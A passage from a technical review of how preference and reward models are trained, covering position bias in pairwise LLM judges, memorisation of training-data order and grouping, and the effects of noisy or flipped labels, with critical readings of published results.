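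Swapping made the judge's verdicts more consistent by 5.4 percentage points, but agreement with GPT-4 rose by only 0.6 points, about one standard error on a test of this size. That would make sense if position mostly decided close comparisons, where the texts gave the judge little reason to prefer either answer. Even with swapping, order affected about a fifth of the verdicts. Nearly three times as much data, without swapping, gave almost the same consistency and clearly better agreement, though swapped copies need no new labels.

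In the last row, where the judge wrote an explanation before its verdict, its net lean toward the first slot shrank from 13.1 points to 4.5. A quarter of its verdicts still depended on the order, but some now favored the first slot and others the second. A judge can therefore have almost no position bias on average and still be sensitive to order on many pairs, either because the effect of the slot varies between pairs or because its verdicts on close pairs are unstable.

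Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024), in *OffsetBias*, found almost the reverse. They trained an eight-billion-parameter judge on about 277,000 examples, with and without adding swapped copies, and tested both versions on three benchmarks. On LLMBar, which includes many attractive answers that don't follow the instructions, swapping raised accuracy from 76.4% to 81.4% and consistency from 88.5% to 91.9%. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by 1.8 points and consistency barely changed. On a benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless answers, accuracy barely changed and consistency fell from 93.2% to 90.0%, although that is a difference of about seven pairs out of 221 distinct ones.

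Park and colleagues conclude that swapping improved accuracy without significantly improving consistency. Their original data may already have been close to balanced. If so, the swapped copies could have helped mainly by adding training examples. Neither their ablation nor the one in *JudgeLM* includes a judge trained on unswapped duplicates, which would separate the effect of the new order from that of the added examples. Both ablations compare only finished judges, so they don't show how position bias changed from one epoch to the next.

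### What an order-flip test measures

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports that the judge RRM-7B scored 75.8 on the benchmark PPE-IFEval with the answers in one order and 29.6 with them reversed. When the order was flipped at random for each pair, it scored 51.0. The two fixed orders average 52.7, so the judge was barely better than guessing, but a test in only the favourable order would have made it look reasonably accurate. The 46.2-point difference also means that reversing the order changed whether the verdict was right on at least 46% of the pairs.

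The size of that difference depends on the benchmark as well as the judge. If the winning answer came first in exactly half the pairs, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 50% in either order, and the difference would be zero. The large difference for RRM-7B almost certainly means that the winners in the benchmark's original order were mostly in one position. A small difference is therefore weak evidence that a judge ignores position. It is also not evidence that the judge picks the better answer. On the same benchmark, one version of another judge, RM-R1-7B, scored 54.8 and 50.4 in the two orders.

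Rubric-ARM, the judge the paper introduces, writes criteria for a prompt before comparing the answers. Its scores differed between the two answer orders by an average of 1.3 points over six benchmarks, compared with 22.1 for RRM-7B. The researchers shuffled the answers during training and credit this with greatly reducing position bias. However, they report no version of Rubric-ARM trained without shuffling, and an earlier judge of the same type, trained only to imitate examples, already differed by only 2.5 points. When they used the finished judge to label pairs for training a policy, they still kept only the pairs on which it gave the same verdict in both orders.

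### How position bias can pass for poor judgement

A judge with a strong position bias may also seem worse at telling good answers from bad ones than it is. Liu and colleagues demonstrate this with an invented judge whose sensitivity γ and position bias β are both 1. The better answer comes first in 40% of its comparisons. Fitting σ(γ·d) to its verdicts without β gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.528, about half the true value. Including β recovers the correct value of 1.

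Balancing the orders doesn't fully solve the problem. When the answers are close in quality, the estimated sensitivity is still only about 1 − D² times the true sensitivity, where D is the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. For a judge that picks the first one 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the estimate is about 36% of the true sensitivity. This happens because σ is steepest at a probability of one half. A strong preference for one position moves the judge's probability away from one half in both orders, so the same difference in quality changes it by less.

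Whether a developer averages probabilities or log-odds therefore affects the result. For the same judge, with β at 2.2, and a pair in which γ·d is 1, the better answer has a 96% chance of winning when it comes first and 23% when it comes second. Averaging these probabilities gives 60%. The antisymmetric score works on the log-odds before σ is applied and gives 73%, the same as the judge would give with no position bias. Cai and colleagues make the same distinction and note that a single set of Bradley–Terry scores generally cannot fit the averaged probabilities.

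Liu and colleagues tested the shrinkage on real judges by estimating position effects on 594 prompts and sensitivities on another 198. Of the 15 judges for which they could compute a ratio, 14 had a higher estimated sensitivity once the fit included position, and the shrinkage closely matched 1 − D². For Llama-4-Scout, the estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts when it judged the same pairs in both orders, and its estimated sensitivity was zero even after the adjustment.

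These results are about interpreting finished judges, but the same arithmetic applies when a biased judge labels training data for another model. In the example with β at 2.2, labels collected in random order would favour the better answer 60% of the time instead of 73%. The slots would look balanced, but the bias would remain in the data as noisier labels.

### Fixed order against redrawn order

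None of these papers trains the same judge with fixed and redrawn orders and tracks both over several epochs. Rubric-ARM could not have tested this, because each round of its training used a separate part of the data for one epoch. Xu and colleagues come closest to comparing random with exact balancing, but only with finished models and lists of scores. In 10 of 12 comparisons, ratings averaged over ten random orders agreed with human ratings about as well as ratings averaged over ten balanced orders. This suggests that redrawing the order at random may work nearly as well as including both orders, although training could behave differently.

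Keeping each pair's order fixed and redrawing it each time the pair appears should give the same results through the first epoch. In the second, training accuracy should rise faster with a fixed order, because the judge can also fit each pair by memorizing which position won. The effect on held-out accuracy is harder to predict. Memorized positions don't help with new pairs, but they do harm only if they affect verdicts on similar texts or replace learning about the answers. If a developer trains on isolated pairs for only one epoch, redrawing the order makes no difference because no pair is repeated.

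## Can a model memorise the order and grouping of its training data?

A reward model can overfit within one epoch because of how its training file groups comparisons, an effect researchers have measured in a preference model. The evidence that models also retain the order of their data comes from language models trained to predict text and, in one case, from image classifiers, so applying it to preference models is an inference.

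### Comparisons that come from one ranking

A ranking of K answers yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. InstructGPT's rankings of nine answers therefore yielded 36 comparisons each, with every answer appearing in eight of them. These 36 labels are far from independent, because if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. The eight comparisons between neighbours in the ranking therefore determine the other 28. A reward model can get all 36 right by memorising one score for each answer, as long as the scores are in the same order as the ranking.

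Suppose a developer shuffles these comparisons among those from other prompts, and the model can recognise answers it has trained on but cannot judge the quality of any answer. An answer that won its first comparison has a two in three chance of beating a different answer in its next. After seven wins, its chance of winning the eighth comparison is eight in nine. The model can therefore predict training labels better than chance during the first epoch, before any comparison repeats, but what it has learned does not help it judge new answers.

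Ouyang and colleagues blamed this correlation for the overfitting they saw in a single pass over shuffled comparisons. Their remedy, which keeps each prompt's comparisons in one batch, uses this loss:

loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

The loss sums over all the prompt's comparisons. At the start of training, when the scores are about equal, each comparison pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down with equal force. The answer ranked fifth of nine has four wins and four losses, so the pushes on its score cancel. In a shuffled file, the same answer gets those eight pushes in up to eight separate updates. The weights change after each one, so the pushes no longer cancel exactly, and each update can fit the model further to details of that particular text.

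The remedy also saves computation, because the model processes each of the nine answers once rather than once per comparison. Each batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, so the epoch took about 516 updates.

InstructGPT is the best evidence that grouping matters, but it is one report without figures, and its remedy also changed how much each prompt counts, which may explain some of the improvement. The loss divides by the number of comparisons, so a prompt with four ranked answers counts as much as one with nine. In a shuffled file, the prompt with nine answers would count six times as much.

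The model memorises the answers here, and the arrangement of the file only determines how many chances it gets to do so. The same should apply to a pairwise judge, although nobody seems to have published a test of this. Putting a prompt's 36 comparisons in one batch would again give each answer a single update, but it would save little computation because the judge still has to read 36 different inputs.

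### A version for uneven batches

Keeping all of a prompt's ranked answers in one batch is difficult when prompts have different numbers of answers and memory is limited. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *CHEEMS*, trained a Chinese reward model on prompts with about five answers each and filled their batches greedily. A prompt's answers all go into the current batch if they fit, and otherwise the excess answers go into later batches. No answer appears in two batches, but comparisons between answers in different batches are lost. If five answers split into three and two, only four of the ten possible comparisons remain.

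Wen and colleagues say that this batching method reduces the risk of overfitting, and cite InstructGPT. Their ablations vary the data but not the batching, so *CHEEMS* shows that the method is workable but adds little evidence that it prevents overfitting. Two epochs gave the best results on the human-labelled part of their data, which had 3,260 prompts and 37,618 comparisons. Repeating whole rankings was evidently not harmful there, whereas the InstructGPT model quickly overfitted when trained for several epochs on ten times as many prompts. The *CHEEMS* model also had a penalty on large scores, which may have helped.

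Their data also suggest how closely real judgements follow a single ranking. On the benchmark that accompanies the training set, people compared answers three at a time, and an algorithm merged any answers whose results formed a cycle. About 20% to 22% of the human judgements conflicted with the resulting ranking, compared with 26% to 32% of GPT-4o's. Real comparisons are therefore harder to predict from one another than they would be if they followed a perfect ranking. Removing the cycles, which Wen and colleagues also did for their training data, makes the remaining labels more consistent and so easier to deduce from one another.

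### When a ranking straddles the test split

Grouping can also hide overfitting. Suppose a developer sets aside one of the 36 comparisons at random for testing and trains on the other 35. In 28 of the 36 cases, the two answers are not neighbours in the ranking, so the outcome follows from the training comparisons. A model that memorised the rest of the ranking and guessed in the other eight cases would average 89% accuracy on this test without having learned anything about what makes an answer good.

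All the comparisons from a prompt have to stay on the same side of the split between training and validation data. Otherwise, held-out accuracy would keep rising while the model memorised, and the decline that a developer is looking for might never appear. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split by user, so no user had prompts in both sets. This also keeps near-identical requests from one user on the same side.

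### The order of pieces inside an input

Suppose a reward model is trained on comparisons between long cookery guides, and a script cuts each guide into four chunks and arranges them. If the script puts the summary first in guides from one source, and guides from that source are usually preferred, the layout predicts the label and the model can learn to score that layout highly. This would work on held-out guides from the same script but fail on guides with a different layout, much as a judge's preference for the first answer fails when the order changes.

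The order of the chunks can also help the model recognise a particular guide. Four chunks have 24 possible orders, so a fixed order such as 3, 1, 4, 2 helps distinguish a guide when it reappears in the second epoch. This probably makes little difference, since a few words are usually enough to identify a guide. Reshuffling the chunks in each epoch would remove this cue, but the model could still recognise the guide by its words. Reshuffling would also damage real evidence of quality, because a sensible order is part of what makes a guide good.

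How much the layout could matter depends partly on which parts of a text a reward model needs. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) cut off the ends of the answers in three preference datasets and trained two-billion-parameter reward models on what remained. The table gives the models' overall RewardBench scores in per cent.

| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
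|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 70.0 | 69.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9 | 73.3 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 63.6 |
| RLHFlow | 66.0 | 72.2 | 69.7 | 62.4 | 55.6 |

Training on the first half of each answer worked about as well as training on the whole answer, and clearly better on RLHFlow. On UltraFeedback's test comparisons, average accuracy was 88% with full answers, 87% with the first 40% of each answer, and 70.5% with the first 10%.

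Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal is concentrated near the beginning, but the table supports only the weaker claim that the beginning is often enough. Every shortened version kept the opening, so the second half of an answer might have worked just as well on its own. Large changes in opposite directions also partly cancel out in the overall scores. With Skywork cut to 40%, the chat score fell from 80.7 to 70.4 while the reasoning score rose from 70.4 to 81.0, so the two models had learned noticeably different things.

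The result makes it more plausible that chunk order could affect a reward model's scores. If the model can get most of its accuracy from the opening, it may learn to rely on whatever usually appears there, and a script that changes which chunk comes first could then change the score substantially. But the experiment did not test rearranged chunks, so it cannot show that a model memorises a layout.

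### Five epochs on books

*Assessing Episodic Memory in LLMs with Sequence Order Recall Tasks* (Pink, Vo and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether training teaches a model the order of a text. The researchers cut nine books that had recently come out of copyright into 116 chunks of 5,000 words, then fine-tuned two language models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on them for five epochs. They also included 3,500 unrelated instruction examples in the training data so that the models could still follow instructions. They then showed each model two passages of 20 or 50 words from a book and asked which came first.

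The models had learned something about the text, because they predicted the passages much better than models trained on the instruction examples alone. But they were no more accurate on the order question, and accuracy had been close to chance before fine-tuning. The eight-billion-parameter model had answered 93% correctly when the relevant excerpt was in its prompt, so the question itself was not the problem. People who had finished one of the books an average of about a week earlier got 64% right with the longer passages.

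A finer measure, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, did improve after one epoch, but the change was tiny. Pink and colleagues note that it could have come from training on long texts rather than any memory of order.

The experiment did not test preference models, which limits what we can conclude about them from its negative result. Training did not reward the tested models for reporting which passage came first, although predicting the next word of a book does depend on order, at least locally. In a preference dataset where layout predicts the winner, the loss would reward the model for using layout, whether or not the model could answer a question about it. So the experiment is evidence against the idea that a few epochs automatically give a model usable knowledge of how distant passages fit together, but a reward model could still learn a simple layout cue.

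### Memorising a list read as one text

The order of comparisons in a file is not part of any input, but language models can memorise the order of a list when they read it as continuous text. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren et al., 2023) uses this to detect whether a model was trained on a public benchmark. If the examples could equally well come in any order, a model that was not trained on the file should assign its published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. The method could detect a benchmark of 1,000 examples in the training text of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, even when the benchmark had appeared there only a few times.

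Oren and colleagues found little sign of widespread contamination in four public models. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a study of language models across many languages, applied the test to models with about seven billion parameters and found that all but one favoured the published order. Some of this effect may not come from memorisation. XQUAD, one of the datasets it flagged, contains several questions about each passage. If these are next to each other in the file, even a model that had never been trained on the file would assign the published order a higher probability. A preference file that stores each ranking's comparisons in a row would have the same problem.

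In these cases the model can read one example while it predicts the next. A reward model can't do this because it reads one answer at a time. A pairwise judge could do it only if the developer packed several comparisons into one input and let the judge read the earlier ones. The judge could then use their outcomes to predict later results from the same ranking.

### A fixed sequence across epochs

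The order of training examples can leave a trace in a model even when the examples never share an input. In *Reawakening knowledge*, Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024) trained a one-billion-parameter language model on 100 news articles, one at a time, with ten updates on each. They went through the articles in the same order for five epochs and measured the loss on all 100 after each one.

In the first epoch, the model gradually forgot the first article as it trained on later ones, as expected. In the second epoch, the loss on the first article rose until about the sixtieth article and then began to fall. By the time the model reached the first article again, it had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten during that epoch. When the researchers reshuffled the other articles in every epoch, the loss on the first one kept rising until the model trained on it again.

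They call this anticipatory recovery and measure it as a fraction of the forgetting:

recovery = (highest loss − loss just before the article returns) / (highest loss − loss just after the previous training on it)

If the loss on an article is 1 after training, rises to 3, and falls to 2 before the model trains on that article again, the recovery is one half, because half of the rise has been reversed. Larger models recovered more, and the effect remained clear with 200 articles. Randomly hiding some of the words, or shifting which part of an article the model trained on, weakened the effect but did not remove it.

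Training on an article lowered the model's loss on the article before it almost as much as on the one after it. This suggests that the model did not mainly learn which article comes next, despite the word "anticipatory". Yang and colleagues suspect that the model comes to represent neighbouring articles in similar ways, so that an update on one also lowers the loss on the others nearby. If so, the model retains which articles were close together but little about their order.

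In a setup closer to preference training, Yang and colleagues also trained two image classifiers on 25 fixed batches of 32 labelled images. Both showed the same recovery, so the effect does not require next-word prediction or batches of one. It was also stronger with Adam, the optimiser Ouyang and colleagues used for their reward model.

Other conditions were very different, since reward models normally get one update per batch instead of ten, and the InstructGPT epoch had about 516 batches. With a single update per article, the recovery was slight and needed a larger learning rate. Any such effect would probably be small in an ordinary reward model, and it could not occur in a one-epoch run.

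If a preference model did memorise the order of its training data, the effect would show up mainly in the training curve. From the second epoch onward, the one-billion-parameter model's average loss on the article it was about to train on was 1.03 with a fixed order, compared with 1.51 when the order changed. These figures cover only articles the model had already trained on, and Yang and colleagues did not examine whether the fixed order also improved generalisation. A developer who trains on a preference file in a fixed order and plots the loss on each batch just before its update could see a similar drop in loss with no gain on new comparisons.

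The ordinary forgetting in this experiment may matter more in practice. If a file has all the comparisons about cooking first and all those about programming last, the final updates come only from programming comparisons, and the model may lose some accuracy on cooking. Held-out accuracy could then fall late in an epoch even if the model has not memorised any order.

### Traces of when a model learned something

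Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, looked for a record of training order inside a language model. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on six datasets in succession, all with the same form but each describing different named entities. They then gave the model test samples about those entities and recorded its activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text.

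The average activations for the six datasets, projected onto a plane, lay on a straight line in the order of training. A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations) could tell early entities from late ones with about 90% accuracy, including entities not used to fit the probe. Differences in the model's confidence or in the size of its activations did not seem to explain the result.

A reward model's final layer is also a weighted sum of activations, so it could in principle extract the same information. But this would rarely help it predict a preference. The two answers in an isolated pair reach the model in the same update, so the trace of when it learned them should be nearly the same for both. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of that trace.

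A pairwise judge could use the memorised order of its training data to predict winners. Suppose the winning answer comes first in every pair in the first half of a file and second in every pair in the second half. Each position wins half the time overall, so checking the totals would not reveal the pattern. But in the second epoch, a judge that could tell early pairs from late ones could name every winner without comparing the answers. No experiment has shown a judge doing this, and the rule would not help with pairs from outside the file.

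## What do wrong labels do to a preference model?

Random labelling errors mostly make a preference model less confident. In most tests, flipping 30% of the labels reduces accuracy only modestly. Errors that follow a pattern do more damage because the model learns the pattern. A model that trains long enough on the same comparisons can also memorise individual wrong labels of either kind.

### Slips, flips and disagreements

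Tapping the wrong button, as in the egg example, is a slip. The simplest statistical model of slips is the random flip, in which every label has the same chance e of being reversed, regardless of the texts.

Real labelling errors are rarely spread evenly. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call noise "instance-dependent" when the chance of an error varies from one text to another. For example, tired people score complex answers inconsistently, and language models used as annotators sometimes favour wordy answers with factual mistakes. Under "class-dependent" noise, the chance of an error depends only on the true label. For a pairwise judge, the true label is "A" or "B", so class-dependent noise would be an annotator's bias toward the answer in one position.

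When people really disagree about which answer is better, neither label is a mistake. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which people could reasonably choose either answer. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for.

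The agreement rate between annotators can't distinguish errors from differences in taste. Wang and colleagues cite an average agreement of about 63% between researchers at Anthropic and the crowd workers who labelled its data. If every comparison has one right answer and both people make independent mistakes at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 63% agreement implies each is wrong about 25% of the time. If the researchers are always right, the workers are wrong 37% of the time. But if nobody makes mistakes and about a quarter of people prefer the other answer in each pair, they also agree about 63% of the time.

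### Estimates for public datasets

Pan and colleagues estimated noise rates for five public datasets:

| Dataset | Annotators | Samples | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP (replies from Reddit) | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

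The estimates come from a software library called Cleanlab, not from optimal transport, the mathematical technique in the paper's title. Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning, in which a classifier predicts each sample's label without having trained on that sample. The library flags the sample if the classifier gives a different label a probability that reaches a threshold. That threshold is the average probability the classifier gives the different label on samples that carry it. Pan and colleagues don't say which classifier they used.

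This procedure measures how hard labels are to predict, not how often they are wrong. If a language model always labels the longer answer as better, a classifier can learn that pattern and Cleanlab will flag almost none of the labels. The low rate for UltraFeedback is therefore weak evidence that its labels are correct.

The high rates for HH and SHP may overstate how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues treat each prompt and answer as one sample with its own label, but these two datasets record only which of two answers won. A good answer that lost to a better one would be labeled bad. A classifier that reads it alone may reasonably classify it as good, which would make the label look wrong even though the comparison was recorded correctly.

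### What a noisy test set does to accuracy

Wrong labels in the held-out data change the measured accuracy even if the model itself stays the same. Suppose a model picks the better answer in a share a of the comparisons, and a share e of the labels are random flips. The model agrees with the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong:

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If 20% of the labels in a test set are flipped at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% will have a measured accuracy of 68%. It matches the label on the 64% of pairs where both are right and the 4% where both are wrong. A perfect model would score 80%, and guessing would score 50% at any noise rate.

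The formula can also be written as e + (1 − 2e)a. With 20% flips, a one-point change in true accuracy changes measured accuracy by only 0.6 points. If a model's true accuracy fell by five points between two epochs, its measured accuracy would fall by three, which would be easier to miss. A developer who knows e can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e).

This correction assumes that the labels are no more likely to be wrong on comparisons the model finds hard. Suppose instead that half of the comparisons are clear, with no wrong labels, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are close, with 40% wrong labels, and the model gets 65% of them right. True accuracy is still 80% and the overall noise rate is still 20%, but the model now agrees with 74% of the labels. The correction would estimate true accuracy at 90%, ten points too high.

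The formula can also help check the Cleanlab estimates. If 39% of HH's labels were random flips, even a perfect model would agree with only about 61% of new HH labels. If a model scored well above that on a large test set, the errors would have to be either less common than estimated or more predictable than random flips.

### When training accuracy is too high

If a share e of the training labels are wrong, a model that always picks the better answer has a training accuracy of 1 − e. Any training accuracy above that means the model is reproducing some of the wrong labels. The excess gives a minimum:

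share of wrong labels reproduced ≥ (training accuracy − (1 − e)) / e

If 20% of the labels in the first section's invented training run are random flips, a model that matches every correct label and no wrong ones has a training accuracy of 80%. Any higher accuracy means that it has matched some wrong labels. Training accuracy was 76% after the first epoch, which doesn't show whether the model had matched any. It was 88% after the second epoch and 97% after the third, so the model had matched at least 40% of the wrong labels and then at least 85%. Held-out accuracy still rose from 70% to 72% in the second epoch, so a model can memorise many wrong labels while improving on new comparisons.

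A preference model can reproduce a wrong label without having memorised it. A model that is 80% accurate against the correct labels will agree with about 20% of randomly flipped labels, because it is wrong on those comparisons anyway. Memorisation is the more likely explanation when the model reproduces a much larger share of the wrong labels in its training data than in held-out data.

The inference is weaker when people's preferences differ, because e then has no clear value. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first answer in every pair, and each label records one person's choice. Counting the minority's choices as wrong puts the ceiling at 60%. But if the person who wrote the prompt also chose the answer, the prompt's wording may reveal something about their taste. For example, someone who uses technical terms may prefer short replies. A model could learn this and exceed 60% on new prompts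 from the same kinds of people without memorising anything.

Errors with a pattern have a similar effect. If annotators wrongly choose the longer answer in a recognisable group of comparisons, the model can exceed the ceiling by learning that habit. It would be reproducing wrong labels, but through a general rule that also predicts the same annotators' labels on held-out data.

### Flipping labels on purpose

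In the best-known flipping experiment, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons from four public datasets, then trained reward models from four language models. The table gives each reward model's accuracy with 30% of labels flipped, as a percentage of its peak accuracy.

| Starting model | HH | UltraFeedback | LMSYS (votes from a chatbot comparison site) | SafeRLHF |
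|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. Their table is less reassuring, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy were 70%, guessing would still reach 71% of that peak. With the same peak, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on HH would have fallen to about 55%, losing roughly three quarters of its advantage over guessing. A model that kept 95% of the peak would score 66.5% and keep more than four fifths of its advantage. The results therefore support robustness on UltraFeedback and LMSYS better than on HH. Shen and colleagues don't report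 the number of epochs, so we can't tell whether repeating the flipped labels lowered accuracy further.

Confidence changed more consistently than accuracy. As the share of flipped labels grew, the models' probabilities for the chosen answers moved toward 50% on all four datasets and at all model sizes. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also reduced the calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. The lower error doesn't mean that noise improved the model, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts the average can have no calibration error.

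Simple arithmetic explains the loss of confidence. If an answer would win with probability p under clean labels, the recorded label favours it with probability

q = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

Suppose correct labels would favor the better of two answers 95% of the time, but 30% of labels are flipped at random. The labels then favor the better answer only 68% of the time. Training on enough of them moves the model's prediction toward 68%, which shrinks the margin between the two answers' scores from 2.9 to 0.75. The better answer still gets the higher score as long as correct labels favor it more than half the time and fewer than half of the labels are flipped. Accuracy therefore need not fall, even though the model is much less confident.

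With a limited dataset, flips also make the preference harder to learn. At a flip rate e of 30%, the average push toward the right answer shrinks to 1 − 2e, or 40%, of its former size, while the random variation in the labels doesn't shrink. To learn a weak preference equally well, a model needs about six times as many comparisons (1/0.4²). The flips may do little harm if the dataset has many more comparisons than the model needs. In the same study, reward models reached 95% of their final accuracy with only 10% to 25% of HH, but needed at least half of SafeRLHF. Flips should therefore have done less harm on HH, but they did more with three of the four starting models, so the loss of useful data can't be the whole explanation.

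### Five epochs with random labels

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) corrupted labels in a dataset where people had recorded how strongly they preferred one answer to another. The scale had seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) through 0 (about equal) to +3 (much better). Their eight-billion-parameter reward model learned which ranges of the margin between the two answers' rewards correspond to each level. They trained it for five epochs under two kinds of noise: one moved a label up or down by one level, and the other replaced it with a level drawn at random. The scores are averages on RewardBench, and the last column is calculated from the design of the experiment.

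| Labels corrupted | Score, one-level shifts | Score, random levels | Clear preferences reversed by random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 | 0% |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 | 21% |
| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 | 32% |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 | 43% |

Making half the labels random reverses only about 21% of the clear preferences and turns another 7% into ties. Three of the seven levels favour the first answer and three favour the second, so many random labels still favour the better answer. This amount of noise produced the drop from 0.843 to 0.757. Shen and colleagues reversed a larger share of preferences in their 30% condition.

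The one-level shifts never reverse a preference. At most, they turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference. Afsharrad and colleagues credit the learned ranges with absorbing systematic errors, but the shifts go up and down equally often, so they introduce little systematic error. A simpler explanation is that the shifted labels keep nearly all the information about which answer is better.

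The scores under shifts also don't fall steadily. The lowest is at 75% corruption and the highest at 100%, which suggests that differences of up to four points could be due to chance, since each condition was trained with only one random seed. That makes the effect of 25% random labels hard to judge. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25% random labels matches the clean baseline, which is true on their second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but the RewardBench score is nearly four points lower. The length of training may differ too, because the clean RewardBench scores are identical to those in their main results, which they describe as coming from eight epochs of training.

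When every label was random, training accuracy barely improved in five epochs. The model had evidently not memorised most of its roughly 8,700 training labels, although it had far more weights than comparisons. Its learning rate was one millionth, the lowest in NVIDIA's experiments, and a higher rate or more epochs might have changed the result. After five epochs on clean labels, a model trained the same way predicted the exact level for 60% of training comparisons and 30% of test comparisons. A model can therefore have a large generalisation gap on ordinary labels even with settings under which it hardly fits random ones.

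Pan and colleagues also flipped labels, but they scored single answers as good or bad. They trained a small network on the fixed internal states of a larger reward model, for up to 600 epochs with early stopping. With 20% of the labels flipped, ordinary training on PKU-SafeRLHF gave a mean squared error of 0.089 on clean test labels, compared with 0.057 for their method, which leaves suspicious samples out of training. They attribute the difference to memorised wrong labels.

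But lower confidence could explain much of the effect. A model that learned the noisy probabilities perfectly and memorised nothing would give an answer that is certainly good an 80% probability of being good, because 80% of such answers are labelled good. Its squared error on clean labels would be 0.04, even though it put every answer on the correct side of 50%. The experiment shows that flipped labels affected the scores, but not how much of the effect came from memorisation.

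### Pairs on which ten models reject the label

Wang and colleagues looked for errors already present in HH. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different random orders, then averaged the ten margins for each pair to get what they call the preference strength. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, which means that the models on average preferred the rejected answer even though they had trained on the opposite label. The models had therefore not memorised most of these labels.

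Wang and colleagues checked whether the labels were wrong by having GPT-4 judge comparisons from the validation set. Among the 500 with the highest preference strength, GPT-4 agreed with the original label 95.6% of the time. For comparisons with a strength near zero, agreement was 54.4%, close to chance. For the 500 with the lowest strength, it was 16.4%, so GPT-4 usually agreed with the ten models rather than the label.

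They then split the training set into ten equal parts by preference strength and trained a new reward model on each part alone. Models trained on either of the two lowest parts did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two parts were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the remaining six did well. When the researchers flipped the labels in the two lowest parts and retrained, validation accuracy improved substantially.

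This is good evidence that the lowest 20% contains a consistent signal that conflicts with the rest of the data, since random labels would have given about 50% accuracy. It is weaker evidence that the labels are mistakes, because Wang and colleagues selected these pairs for disagreeing with models trained on the whole dataset. If a fifth of the labels came from people with unusual but sincere tastes, a model trained on those labels alone would also predict everyone else's labels badly. GPT-4's verdicts make it more likely that the labels are mistakes, but GPT-4 could share the majority's taste.

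Training on one part of the data alone also doesn't show how much that part hurts a model trained on everything, so Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset with and without corrections to the suspicious labels. The model trained without corrections scored higher on the original validation labels, but its accuracy fluctuated considerably on comparisons that GPT-4 had relabelled. On those comparisons, the models trained with corrections were more stable and did better overall.

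The uncorrected model's advantage on the validation comparisons probably came from learning a pattern that the original annotators followed in both sets. That pattern could be a shared error or a preference that GPT-4 doesn't have. Wang and colleagues say that the model overfitted to noise, but it had not trained on the validation comparisons, so memorising individual training labels can't explain its advantage on them. Held-out accuracy can't reveal a shared error, just as it can't reveal a general bias toward one slot.

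The corrections also affected policy training. Without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, policies trained against the corrected reward models drifted at a steady rate, while those trained against the uncorrected model drifted rapidly and unevenly late in training.

### Why the same noise rate can be harmless or harmful

The effect of wrong labels depends on which comparisons are mislabeled, as well as how many. If the chance of an error is ρ(x) for a particular kind of comparison, the earlier arithmetic applies with ρ(x) in place of e. The model still learns the right answer where ρ(x) is below 50%, but the wrong one where it is above 50%.

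Two datasets with the same share of wrong labels can affect a preference model differently. Assume that both are large, every comparison has a right answer, and 20% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are random flips, a model can learn to pick the better answer every time with enough data, although it will agree with only 80% of new labels. If instead the annotators are always wrong about one recognisable fifth of the comparisons, such as those where a false answer sounds confident, the model will learn to make the same mistakes. Its true accuracy will be 80% however much data it has, but it will agree with 100% of new labels from the same annotators, so its measured accuracy will be higher than the first model's.

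Most flipping experiments resemble the first dataset, while the lowest parts of HH may be more like the second. The robustness Shen and colleagues found therefore doesn't conflict with the harm Wang and colleagues found.

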